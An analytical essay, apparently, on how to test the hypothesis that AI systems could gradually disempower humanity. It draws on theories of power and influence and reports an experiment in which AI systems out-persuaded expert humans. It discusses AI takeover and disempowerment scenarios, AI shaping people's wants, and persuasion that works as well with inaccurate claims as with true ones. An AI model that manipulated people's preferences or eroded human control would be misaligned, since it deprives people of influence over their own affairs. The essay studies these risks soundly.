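# Measuring human influence as a test of gradual disempowerment

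## The claim of gradual disempowerment and the difficulty of testing it

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture bit by bit, until nobody can reverse the loss. This would happen as AI systems took over the work and judgement that these institutions now get from people. The loss would result from the combined choices of firms, governments and individuals, each doing what suits them at the time, and would not require any AI system to seize power.

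Most writing on catastrophic risk from AI deals with abrupt events, such as a group misusing a powerful system or a system with its own goals turning on the people who built it. Slower versions have circulated for some years. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warned in 2019 of a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which machine learning makes society better at getting whatever it can measure. Critch and Russell (2023) described competition forcing companies to hand over control to AI systems step by step. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales asked what human disempowerment means and which empirical claims must hold before the empowerment of AI leads to it. In January 2025, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set out the argument in the form people now discuss in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The same six authors published a conference version, *Humanity Faces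 Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main venues.

### The argument in six steps

The argument runs as follows.

1. The economy, the state and culture respond to human action, and by and large they deliver what people want. Nothing in their nature guarantees this.
2. Two channels keep them that way. People steer institutions on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human labour and thought, and so have reason to keep people reasonably well served.
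3. If institutions come to need less human labour and thought, both channels weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people. AI systems may chase those rewards more effectively than people do, and so widen the gap.
5. The three systems act on one another, so trouble in one tends to spread. A company can turn economic power into favourable regulation, and the regulation into more economic power.
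6. If the drift goes far enough in all of them together, people end up disempowered, "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". At the extreme they could no longer keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. The deliberate channel, which includes strikes, boycotts and elections, is familiar. Dependence is harder to see because, as Kulveit and colleagues remark, nobody has ever lived without it. Their example is a cup of coffee. A customer can buy one because farmers, hauliers and baristas all work for their own reasons, and the customer has money to spend mainly because he or she also does work that somebody needs. Wages have taken around 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of it, so people are on both sides of most transactions. If wages disappeared, consumer spending would too,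 unless somebody redistributed income on an unprecedented scale.

States have depended on their citizens for taxes, administration and military service. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse orders. Culture has also depended on people, because ideas have so far needed human minds to carry them. An ideology that ruined the community holding it therefore tended to disappear when that community lost out to others. If AI systems can produce ideas and pass them to each other, that limit on how harmful an ideology can become no longer applies.

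The two channels are connected, so in the third step the loss of dependence also weakens deliberate control. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If the employer can switch to AI labour, the union still has the right to strike, but that right is much less useful. On this account, elections can weaken in the same way, since citizens may go on voting for politicians who rely on AI systems for their legislative proposals and even their understanding of existing law.

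Competition is the main reason people would let gradual disempowerment happen. A firm that keeps a person in charge of every decision is slower and more expensive to run than a rival that doesn't, and a government that insists on human officers or administrators fears falling behind one that doesn't. The obvious remedies also tend to move the problem elsewhere, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. For example, if a government taxes the profits of automated companies and pays everyone an income, household spending recovers, but citizens now depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes, and the state gains leverage over them.

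The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, but they remain well off, perhaps better off than today, through capital ownership, redistribution or a basic income. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet even their basic needs, though the economy around them may be enormously rich, because AI operations outbid them for land, energy and raw materials or because markets stop supplying goods that only people want. The paper compares relative disempowerment to the situation of Indigenous cultures in North America, many of which produce more elaborate art than before and have stronger ties with one another but are still marginal within the states that surround them.

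### Why the claim is hard to test

If relative disempowerment were under way, output would be growing, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that crime and petty corruption might fall while public services improved. Wages might mislead as well. In a simplified model they plot, based on simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise early in automation and collapse only later, though still before automation is complete. For quite a long time, the figures people usually use to judge how a country is doing would look much the same whether the hypothesis was true or false.

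Asking people whether they are content would not settle the matter, since what people want changes along with their institutions. The paper concedes this in a footnote on culture, which observes that many earlier societies would have found the modern Western idea of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. It answers that one can still study how cultural patterns affect human welfare. This answer is of limited help because people on either side of a large cultural change may disagree about what welfare is. The political theorist Steven Lukes described a form of power that works by shaping what people want. The review of theories of power in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) says the characteristic sign of this form is that the subject reports no grievance.

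Observers can therefore disagree about whether the same change is decline or progress. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a summary of the argument for general readers, did not object to people losing power as long as something "better and smarter" took over. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a largely critical essay, tries to construct the most convincing version of the scenario, in which people's values adapt fully to events. They come to think it is fine for AI systems to pursue their own aims, they support AI rights, and they stop wanting to hear where things are heading. A survey taken late in that scenario would find widespread approval. Someone could accept every fact in it and still regard the whole process as ordinary social change, of the sort older generations have always disliked.

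The hypothesis also says that the loss of influence becomes irreversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to civilisational collapse, counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and no realistic means of restoring it remains. A low measurement of human influence today would establish only the first condition.

### Complaints of vagueness

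Readers began asking for more precision soon after the paper appeared. One commenter on the authors' online summary, who took the risk seriously, wanted more concrete scenarios and empirical claims, and noted the passage on oil states as one of the few places that had them. The commenter asked for a story, even a caricature, in which each step was plausible and AI systems ended up with power, because every version they could think of ended with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians holding it. One of the authors replied that much of the harm would come from the combined effects of competition, without any single decision looking obviously bad. If so, the claim is abstract partly because of its subject, and this makes it harder to check.

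*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a similar complaint at greater length. It finds the discussion too abstract to assess and asks for particular activities that harm people, such as heavy emissions or an end to food production, with some estimate of how strong the incentive to pursue them would be. This complaint stems from a disagreement about ownership. The essay argues that if people lose their wages but a minority of them still own the machines, income flows to those owners, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn for themselves. It therefore expects most of the plausible paths to end either in a few people holding extreme power or in a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning systems that do not pursue what their owners intend. It puts the remaining case, in which every human loses out even though the technical problem of alignment has been solved, at roughly a tenth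 as likely. That figure is a guess in what the essay calls "very rough" notes. But the essay exposes a real gap in the hypothesis, because "human influence" might mean the influence of most people or of any people at all. A world run by a dozen shareholders would confirm the claim on the first reading and contradict it on the second.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, Jedlička (2026) raises a sociological objection, calling gradual scenarios "insufficiently sociologically specified" and arguing that they contain only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose their livelihoods to machines have usually fought back, from the Luddites of 1811–1812 and the Swing Riots of the 1830s to the Hollywood writers who struck over AI in 2023, and such resistance can slow a development or redirect it. Jedlička grants that the early revolts often had little lasting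 effect, but considers the scenarios improbable because they leave out mechanisms that would change the forecast.

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, an ICML paper, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) apply the idea of gradual disempowerment to armed forces, where commanders have strong reasons to prefer the faster system. They worry that humans could lose control in steps too small to notice until their authority has already gone. They write that even within this one domain, the subject needs exploratory research towards "a formal framework that clearly defines it".

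These are complaints that the hypothesis is vague and lacks detail, not that it is unfalsifiable. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. "Wages will fall next year" is falsifiable, but "wages will fall eventually" is not, because no year's figures can contradict it. A vague claim may turn out to be falsifiable once somebody says what it means, but until then its defenders can read almost any news as support, and its critics can dismiss the same news.

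### Measuring influence instead of judging values

The proposed solution is to measure how much people's choices still determine what happens in society, rather than whether society is getting better. Human influence, in this sense, is the extent to which outcomes would differ if people chose or acted differently. For example, two residents may disagree about whether a city's budget is good but agree on whether it would have been different had voters wanted something else. If voters' wishes would have changed the budget twenty years ago but would not today, their influence over it has fallen. Such a measure would make it possible to refute the hypothesis, for instance if AI took over most work and people's choices still made as much difference as before.

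This approach comes from several texts written with somewhat different aims. Kulveit and colleagues have a section on estimating disempowerment that lists candidate metrics for the economy, culture and politics, but they admit that many of these systems have no external reference point to measure against. Readers of a blog post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, suggested further measures, and one proposed looking at software interfaces, which may come to suit AI systems better than people. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* gives the most precise version. It starts from the political scientist Robert Dahl's 1957 definition, which measures one person's power over another by how far the first can get the second to do things the second would not otherwise do. Its mathematical model uses what the second person would otherwise have done as the baseline. The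 model does not cover the shaping of people's wants, the part of the original claim that made it so hard to test.

Other texts include values in their account of human influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI models, connects its findings to the larger scenario of gradual disempowerment by asking whether teams of people and AI produce work that expresses different values from the work of people alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* places human agency on a scale from 0 to 1 but cautions that somebody has to decide which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. Even those who want to measure human influence therefore disagree about whether a measure can be free of value judgements.

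The 2025 paper does not fit the remedy well. It defines "alignment" as "the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want", applies the word to institutions as well as AI systems, and takes no position on whether those institutions are ethical or just. This keeps ethics out of the definition, but getting what one wants is different from having influence over what happens, and the paper's six-step argument moves from one to the other without noting the change. The first step is that institutions satisfy human preferences, the third is that they will do so less, and the sixth is that people will be unable to influence outcomes. The two already differ in the paper's description of relative disempowerment, where people may have most of what they want but little say in it. People could also gain influence without getting more of what they want. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a direct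 democracy would satisfy citizens' preferences any better in the long run, even though it would give them more influence over the state, because it would leave the state more exposed to harmful shifts in culture.

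## Influence, control, participation and getting what one wants

Influence is different from getting what one wants, but the two are easily confused because people with influence usually get more of what they want. In *The Concept of Power*, Dahl illustrates the difference by comparing two men who give orders to drivers. The first stands on a street corner and commands all drivers to keep to the right, which they would have done anyway. The second is a policeman at a junction where most cars go straight ahead. He orders them to turn, and they do. Both men get what they asked for, but only the policeman has power over the drivers, because he changes what they do.

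Dahl measured power as the probability that someone does a thing when another person acts, minus the probability that they do it when that person does not act. Suppose the US Senate is 40 per cent likely to raise taxes if the President appeals for it on television and 10 per cent likely otherwise. The President's power, using that method on that question, is 0.3. If a professor recommends a book and the chance that a student reads it over the holidays stays at one in a hundred, his power is zero. If he threatens to fail the student and the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, his power is 0.98. The man on the street corner has zero power over the drivers because they would drive the same way without him.

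Human influence rests on the same comparison but covers more, because Dahl considered only relations between people, while gradual disempowerment also concerns what machines do. Gilabert's definition in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* fits better. It says that agents have power over an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. The outcome may be another person's behaviour, the course of a river or an AI system's refusal of a loan.

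Participation means that people are present in a process, whether or not they affect its result. It is much easier to observe than influence and can be a poor guide to it. Dahl imagined a company whose president announces every new policy and gets immediate compliance from his top officials, but the head of sales had suggested each policy to him beforehand. Anyone who studied only the announcements would credit the president with influence that may largely belong to the head of sales. Dahl proposed recording the order in which people revealed their positions, and he thought researchers could also learn a good deal from such a record about who was running the Soviet Union.

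### Influence that people cannot aim

Someone can have a large influence on an outcome without being able to use that influence. In Gilabert's example, a person accidentally falls into a pond and displaces some water. They caused the water to move, but they did not exercise any power as an agent. In Dahl's example, whenever a father asks his son to stay home on Saturday and mow the lawn, the son goes swimming, though he would otherwise have stayed home. On Dahl's measure the father's power is below zero, which Dahl calls negative power. The father affects what his son does, but he can't use that effect until he notices the pattern.

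Control is influence that people can use to bring about the outcome they intend and to correct it when it goes wrong. Dahl used "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably in his essay, but accepted that other purposes would need distinctions between them. The difference between influence and control matters for gradual disempowerment because people may keep affecting large systems long after they stop directing them. For example, millions of users shape what a recommendation algorithm shows by what they click on, though perhaps none of them intended the result.

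### Power that goes unused

In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), the philosopher Peter Morriss treated power as an ability, and people have many abilities they never use. A referee has the power to send a player off even in a match where nobody commits a foul. A record of past interventions therefore does not measure power, since someone who never intervened may have had no need to.

Morriss also distinguished ability from what he called ableness. Roughly, an ability is what someone could do in suitable conditions, and ableness is what they can do in their actual conditions. A strong swimmer in a desert has the ability to swim but not the ableness. Similarly, voters can't use their right to choose between policies when all the candidates propose the same one.

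Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, accepts this distinction but disputes Morriss's further claim that it is a fallacy to equate power with the resources that make it possible, such as money. Dowding replies that it is not a fallacy if we measure resources relative to what others have, because what money can do depends on how much of it everyone else holds. If he is right, a household could undergo relative disempowerment while its income rose every year, because other incomes were rising faster.

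### Luck

In *Power and Luck*, Lukes and Haglund (2005) quote definitions from the political theorist Brian Barry's 1980 article "Is it better to be powerful or lucky?" Luck is "the probability of getting what you want without trying". Decisiveness is the increase in that probability if one does try. Power is different from both, and a person has more of it the wider the range of opposition they could face from other people and still change the outcome.

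Suppose a residents' association wants a new park and the council likes parks. The association has a 70 per cent chance of getting one if it does nothing and a 75 per cent chance if it campaigns, so its luck is 0.7 and its decisiveness is 0.05. A second association faces a hostile council, and a campaign would raise its chances from 10 per cent to 60. The first association is more likely to get its park, but the second's campaign would make ten times as much difference. Lukes and Haglund make the same point about countries. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica, but that does not make it more powerful.

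A person's luck and decisiveness change when other people change their minds, but on Dowding's version of the definition their power does not, because it already accounts for how they would fare whatever everyone else wanted. Power is therefore harder to measure, since the record covers only what other people actually wanted.

Researchers can sometimes separate influence from luck, which a simple count of successes would mix together. Selck and Steunenberg (2004), in *Between Power and Luck*, compared what the European Parliament wanted from EU legislation with what it got. They then used models of the legislative process to estimate how much was due to the Parliament's own power and how much to luck, meaning that other EU bodies took similar positions. They found that the Parliament had been rather influential under co-decision, the procedure that required its agreement, but that luck had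 also helped.

Preference satisfaction, the extent to which people get what they want, is also an ambiguous measure of influence. People may get what they want because they have power, or because whoever makes the decisions happens to choose it.

### Dependence

Barry's definition of luck is hard to apply to people who have no need to try. Dowding says that some groups are "systematically lucky", meaning that other people give them what they want as a by-product of how society works. His main example is capitalists in a democracy. A government that faces regular elections is unlikely to attempt a move to socialism, so capitalists seldom have to prevent one. Dowding (2003) defended this idea against criticism from Barry.

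Lukes and Haglund think Dowding mistakes power for luck. A government's electoral prospects depend heavily on what business owners do, so owners constrain politicians simply by carrying on their normal business, without having to lobby or threaten anyone. They add that owners have more power in some countries than in others, and they point to Scandinavian income distribution and welfare as evidence that political choices account for the difference. Their objection seems right in this example, because Dowding's own test says that a merely lucky group cannot respond when someone challenges its interests, and owners can respond by ceasing to invest.

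The owners have leverage because the government depends on their investment. In Dahl's terms, this dependence is a base of power, a resource that is "inert, passive" until someone exploits it. The owners' case suggests that exploiting it can take very little effort, because politicians anticipate the consequences.

An institution can depend on people who have little influence over it. The United States needed its air traffic controllers in the early 1980s, and President Reagan still broke their strike. People have leverage only if they can withhold what the institution needs and the institution can't readily get it elsewhere. When an employer could easily replace any one worker but could not manage if they all left, the workers' leverage depends on whether they can organise.

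### Whether people lose power when AI gains it

Bales distinguishes three forms of human disempowerment. In *domination*, AI systems have illegitimate power over people. The word "illegitimate" excludes cases like a good basketball coach, who gets players to do what they otherwise wouldn't, but with their consent and for their benefit. *Incapacitation* is the loss of people's capacity to build a flourishing life, which includes getting food and shelter and forming relationships. *Disenfranchisement* is the loss of humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

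Bales argues that AI systems could gain a great deal of power *to* do things without anyone else losing any. This differs from power *over* someone, which always requires a person who is subject to it. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, may become rich and able to do much more than before, and the patients can do more as well. People who write about AI takeover mostly have power to do things in mind, since they define power as whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of goals.

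Philosophers disagree about the division between "power to" and "power over". According to *Some reflections on the power to/power over debate* (2017), Pamela Pansardi denied that it was useful, and Morriss defended it. Bales's argument can hold either way, because it needs only some cases in which one party gains and others lose nothing, and the cancer cure is one.

The connection between AI's gains and people's losses therefore differs for each form. Domination is the simplest case, since AI systems that dominate people necessarily leave them in a worse position. Bales suggests that AI systems would try to dominate people only if they were strong enough to overpower them but still weak enough to benefit from human labour or be threatened by human resistance, and that even then trade might serve them better than force. Whether AI's gains incapacitate people depends on how AI systems acquire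 resources and what they do with them. A new mining technique might leave more metal for everybody, whereas a system that took over most farmland would leave people hungry.

Disenfranchisement is harder to define because Bales describes it both as humans lacking influence and as AI systems, rather than humans, playing the key role. If people settle a thousand important matters today, and in fifty years still settle those thousand while AI systems settle a million new ones, people will have as much influence as before but a tiny share of the total. In Bales's own example, people keep most of the Earth and govern themselves well, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy in which humans have no say. He counts this as disenfranchisement but leaves it partly open whether to call it disempowerment, since he finds it hard to separate that question from whether the outcome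 would be bad.

Most of his paper is about AI systems that actively seize power, especially ones with vast, open-ended goals. In footnotes he allows that many systems with modest goals might together incapacitate or disenfranchise people without any of them aiming to. This possibility is very close to the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, but he sets it aside because modelling how so many systems interact would take a separate paper.

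### Four cases

Influence, control, participation and getting what one wants give different results for a constitutional monarch who signs every law, an owner who leaves a business to a manager but can dismiss him, an official who approves every AI recommendation unread, and a citizen who gets what he wants from a system he cannot affect.

| Case | Participation | Influence | Control | Leverage from dependence | Preference satisfaction |
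|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monarch | Yes | Very little | No | Very little | Only if ministers happen to agree |
| Owner | Not in daily decisions | Yes | Yes, if able to judge the manager's work | Yes | Usually |
| Official | Yes | Yes, over each decision | No | Very little | Only if the recommendations happen to suit |
| Citizen | No | No | No | No | Yes |

A constitutional monarch takes part in making every law by signing it, but changes almost none of them. The state formally needs the signature, but it can usually get around a refusal. When King Baudouin of Belgium refused to sign a law liberalising abortion in 1990, his ministers declared him unable to reign and signed it themselves, and parliament restored his powers within two days. In Morriss's terms, he had the legal ability to refuse but not the ableness to stop the law. A monarch may still have some influence through private conversations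 with ministers, but the signatures are not evidence of it.

The owner's position is the reverse. She may not have made a business decision for years, yet the manager chooses with her wishes in mind because she could replace him. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (Riker, 1964) discusses the view that power is essentially the ability to restrict the range of outcomes. The owner has power in this sense, because she rules out whatever would get the manager dismissed and leaves the rest to him. Her control depends on her being able to tell when the business is going wrong, and on somebody else being capable of running it. If the manager is the only person who understands the company, or its accounts have become too complicated for her to follow, she keeps the right to dismiss him, but it loses most of its usefulness. The same would apply to an owner who put an AI system in charge.

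Whether the official has influence depends on what one compares. If he rejected a recommendation, the rejection would stand, so outcomes do depend on his choice. If his office abolished the post and let the system's recommendations take effect directly, every outcome would be the same, because he approves them all whatever they contain. Human influence is defined by what would happen if he chose differently, so by that definition he has influence. But he has no control, because he doesn't know what he is approving and so can't aim for a result or notice a mistake. He could regain control by reading the files, provided he has the time and knowledge to judge them. If four hundred arrive every morning, he has the ability to check any one of them but not the ableness to check them all.

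The citizen gets what he wants but has no part in bringing it about. In Barry's terms, he has perfect luck and no decisiveness. This description fits two different systems. One delivers the same things whatever he wants, and he happens to like them. The other provides whatever he wants, so what he receives would change if his tastes did. The second system gives him a limited sort of influence, even though he cannot change the system or keep it running. If it stopped providing what he wants, he could do nothing about it, and some philosophers would object to that even if it never stopped. A system might also shape his wishes to suit what it already provides. A survey of his satisfaction would not distinguish between these cases.

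### Whose influence

All four cases concern a single person, but gradual disempowerment is a claim about people in general. "Human influence" could mean the influence of any human at all, the influence of the typical person, or humanity's ability to change course if everyone acted together.

A dictator whose army, police and economy all ran on AI would need nobody's obedience. He would decide almost everything in the country, and no other person would decide anything. If human influence means that some human decides, there would be as much of it as ever, and he would have more than any ruler before him, but the influence of the typical person would have nearly disappeared. Bales uses "disenfranchisement" in the first sense, since he writes that it would exclude even the "dictatorial whims of a single human". Humanity would therefore not be disenfranchised in the dictator's country, though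 Bales recognises a group using AI to seize power from everyone else as another kind of disempowerment. The dictator may also have less influence than he appears to, because if he began approving his AI generals' plans without reading them, he would be in the same position as the official in the previous case.

The typical person's influence is awkward to measure one person at a time. A single vote almost never changes a national election, so an individual voter in a large democracy scores close to zero, as does a subject of the dictator. But a majority of voters acting together can remove a government, while in the AI-run dictatorship everyone except the dictator could agree and still change nothing. Any useful measure therefore has to include what a person can do together with others in the same position.

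Humanity's influence as a whole is what people could change if all of them, including the dictator, acted together. It can stay high even when no individual or government has much influence. For example, several governments might automate their armed forces only because their rivals are doing so, although all of them would prefer to stop. They could stop safely only by acting together. Dowding attributes much of the powerlessness of groups to such collective action problems, which can defeat a group even when nobody opposes it. Lukes and Haglund reply that powerful people often create or maintain the obstacles, as when American companies make it hard for workers to form unions. On either view, humanity may have the ability to change course without the ableness. A measure that assumed everyone would cooperate could show a high level of human influence when nobody was in a position to use it.

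These meanings call for different evidence, since typical people could lose their leverage while a few owners still decided everything. Researchers also can't just add up everybody's influence. Dahl compared his own power to bring ten students to a Friday afternoon exam with the power of the New Haven police to stop about half the drivers near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He concluded that any ranking of the two would be arbitrary, because no single scale combines the number of people affected, the kind of behaviour and the change in its probability. A formal measure of influence has to choose a way to combine them or avoid needing one.

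A 2026 definition complicates matters further by including values. Under this definition, disempowerment occurs when "humans, or human-endorsed values" lose causal influence over decisions, infrastructure and the future course of the systems people live in. Read literally, either loss is enough. Factory farming would qualify because the concern for animals that many people profess has little effect on how the industry works, even though people own the farms, write the regulations and buy the meat. An AI system that faithfully applied the values people hold today for the next two hundred years and let nobody revise them would also qualify, because those values would have all the influence and living people would have none.

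This makes the hypothesis easier to confirm and harder to refute, because a supporter needs to find only one kind of loss, while a critic has to show that neither has occurred. A more generous reading of the phrase is that human influence survives as long as either people or their values still shape events. On that reading, neither example is a case of disempowerment, and the two-hundred-year AI system might count as a success. Someone would also have to decide which values people endorse, and the owners of factory farms would probably answer differently from their critics.

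## Whether influence can be measured without judging values

If the two residents with opposed views of their city's budget could both accept a measure of influence, that measure is descriptive, meaning that it doesn't require a prior judgment about which values or outcomes are good. This works well enough for one budget, but gradual disempowerment concerns thousands of decisions over several decades. Anyone who claims that people's influence has fallen overall must decide how much each decision counts, how to treat wants that AI systems may have shaped, and which year to compare the present with. Any of these choices could involve value judgments.

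### Counting and weighting decisions

Philosophers and economists have had much the same argument about freedom. To say that one country is freer than another, somebody has to add up very different liberties, and the simplest method is to count people's options. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, the economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990) showed that three plausible assumptions leave no other method. As Foster (2010) explains in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, the assumptions are:

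1. Any two sets with only one option each offer equal freedom, since neither offers a choice.
2. A set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing the same option from both, does not change how they rank.

Pattanaik and Xu proved that only one transitive ranking satisfies all three. In that ranking, set A offers at least as much freedom as set B exactly when A has at least as many options. The first and third assumptions make all sets of the same size equal, because swapping their options one at a time doesn't change the ranking. The second and third mean that every extra option increases freedom.

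Counting options goes wrong when some are nearly identical. Suppose one traveller can take a blue car or a train, and another can take a blue car or a red car. Under the first assumption, having only the train gives as much freedom as having only the red car. Under the third, adding the blue car to both leaves the travellers equally free, although most people would say the first has more choice. If the second traveller also gets a green car, he counts as freer than the first. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting a "naive principle".

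To find which assumption caused the problem, Foster weakened the second and third. The second now required only that an extra option not reduce freedom, and the third covered adding options but not removing them. The only rankings left were those that count options up to some fixed number and ignore any beyond it. The first assumption is therefore the main source of the problem, because it keeps the rankings from taking into account what the options are.

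Counting decisions is a flawed way to measure influence for the same reason. Suppose a city gives its residents the final say over the colour of forty park benches and hands policing over to an AI system. The residents have lost one decision and gained forty. Few people would call this a gain in influence, but giving policing more weight than benches requires judging that it matters more.

The philosopher Charles Taylor concluded that nobody can say how free people are without judging which of their purposes are important. In his 1979 essay *What's wrong with negative liberty*, he compared Britain with communist Albania, which had banned religion but had few traffic lights. Most people in Britain worshipped once a week at most, whereas drivers in London stopped at lights several times a day. If we only count how many acts are restricted, Albania might be the freer country. The economist Amartya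 Sen also rejects value-neutral weights, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty*. He cares about people's real freedom to live in ways they "value and have reason to value". On this view the first assumption is plainly wrong, since it implies that a woman whose only option is the job she wants is exactly as free as one whose only option is a job she hates.

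The philosopher Ian Carter defends an empirical measure. In an interview with Costella (2021), *Grounding Equal Freedom*, he says that liberals treat freedom as "an independent standard of evaluation" rather than defining it through other goods such as well-being. If we weight options by how good they are, saying that people have become freer means little more than that their options have improved. Likewise, if we weight influence by how good its results are, "human influence has fallen" comes to mean that things have got worse, and the measure can't settle the two residents' disagreement. Carter's *Interpersonal Comparisons of Freedom* adds that value-laden measures cause "grave problems" when we compare one person's freedom with another's.

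Carter proposes to measure freedom by the extent of the physical changes people can make to their surroundings. He thinks this avoids overcounting near-identical options. On this measure, a shopper with twenty-one brands of washing powder does not have three times the freedom of a shopper with seven, because each extra brand adds little more than the ability to take a different box off the shelf. A defender of this approach can also answer Taylor without saying that religion is valuable. A ban on religion prevents many actions, such as holding services, teaching children and publishing books, whereas a red light delays one journey.

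The physical measure has its own problems, which Garnett (2015) discusses in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*. The philosopher Matthew Kramer pointed out that Carter's formula counts combinations of actions, so it counts washing clothes again for each brand of washing powder. Carter accepted that the formula needed revision. Garnett adds an example of two restaurants, one with fifty different wines and the other with fifty merlots. Drinking any of them has much the same physical effects, yet the first list clearly offers more variety.

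The economist Robert Sugden objected more generally that every measure has to divide the world into separate options, and that people divide it according to what they normally want. He asked why physics should be the standard when a biologist or an artist would divide the world differently. Carter replied that Sugden had confused two properties. A measure is *value-independent* if someone can justify it without appealing to any values. Carter admits that his measure is not, since he defends it by appealing to autonomy and progress. But it can still be *value-neutral*, because it does not imply that one ethical outlook is better than its rivals.

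Garnett thinks Carter is broadly right, though he would combine the quantity of people's options with their variety and the importance of particular liberties. Judgements of variety also depend on human interests, but people with opposed values often agree about variety. Two people may agree that a choice between two packets of contraceptives is narrower than a choice between contraception and abortion, but disagree about which choice is more valuable.

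Residents who disagree about what the police should do can still agree that policing affects more people, uses more public money and limits more later decisions than the colour of a bench. Each of these three differences is a descriptive basis for weighting decisions when measuring human influence. But they will sometimes give different results, and we would need some other reason to choose between them.

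### Wants that somebody else has shaped

Suppose an AI system persuades most of a city's residents to want harsher policing, and the council provides it. If the residents had wanted something else, the council would have done something else. By the usual measure, which compares these two outcomes, the residents have a great deal of influence, even though the AI system determined what they would ask for.

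Lukes described this problem in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), which distinguishes three dimensions of power. The first, which Dahl studied, is winning open disputes over decisions. The second is keeping issues off the agenda, which AI systems might also do. The third is shaping people's wants so that no dispute arises. Foster gives an example that shows how hard the third is to detect. Jill is a new graduate who would like to be a civil engineer but becomes a teacher. In one version, her society has removed engineering from the jobs open to women. In another, people in her village have pressed her to adopt a local chieftain's preferences. If the pressure works so well that she comes to want to teach, she gets the job she wants, and comparing her wishes with their results will show nothing wrong.

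Lukes argued that shaping people's wants is an exercise of power over them when it goes against their real interests, meaning what they would choose if they could choose autonomously. He drew on Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring Indiana steel towns, and thought it safe to assume that people would rather not be poisoned. East Chicago acted against the pollution in 1949, but Gary, which US Steel had built and dominated, did not act until 1962.

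Critics object that an observer who identifies someone's real interests is claiming to know better than that person what is good for them. This objection is weak in Gary, because almost everyone wants clean air, but much stronger when the subject is immigration or religion. A conservative and a socialist may each think the other side's voters have been deceived, and each will then see Lukes's third dimension of power acting on those voters.

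One way around the objection is to ask what caused a desire, without judging whether the desire is good for the person who has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the type of a constraint from its source. Manipulation creates an obstacle inside a person's mind, but its source is somebody else. Whether somebody else produced a belief or desire is a question about cause and effect, which researchers can answer with experiments.

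*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with an AI system or a human persuader, and asked for a second rating. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic. The difference between the groups estimates how far a persuader moved people from what they would otherwise have thought, without anyone having to decide what they ought to think.

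Compared with the control group, ordinary people working as persuaders shifted opinions by 4.7 points, and the best performers from an earlier persuasion tournament shifted them by 7.2. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted them by 8.3, but they had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. AI systems beat these groups by 8.2, 5.6 and 4.6 points respectively. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to people.

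Some of the debaters returned for a second experiment after practising against the AI that had beaten them. They still lost by 4.1 points. The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers limited it to about the same message length and writing speed as a debater. Without that limit, it wrote replies of almost 300 words in under a second and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limit. The number of claims predicted how persuasive a conversation was. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants largely failed to tell them apart.

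The effects also extended to behaviour. In the last experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence over the control group, and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

But most of the effect on opinions faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the shift due to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift due to human persuaders was no longer detectable. In a new donation decision about four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither AI nor human persuaders had a detectable effect. The study is strong evidence that researchers can measure how opinions are shaped, but much weaker evidence that a single conversation has a lasting effect on what people want. Repeated conversations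 might do more, but the experiments did not test this. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and people who would avoid such conversations may respond differently.

The experiments don't show whether the participants were manipulated or learned something. A person who changes his mind after hearing 37 true and relevant facts has arguably gained control over his opinions. Fact-checking the claims helps to separate the two without a theory of real interests, but only partly, since a persuader can mislead people by carefully selecting true statements. A shift in opinion also doesn't show that humans as a whole have lost influence, because people chose which side the AI would argue in these experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that in real campaigns, influence could pass to whoever can afford the best systems or to the companies that supply them, though cheap persuasion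 might also help small charities and activists.

### Choosing a reference period

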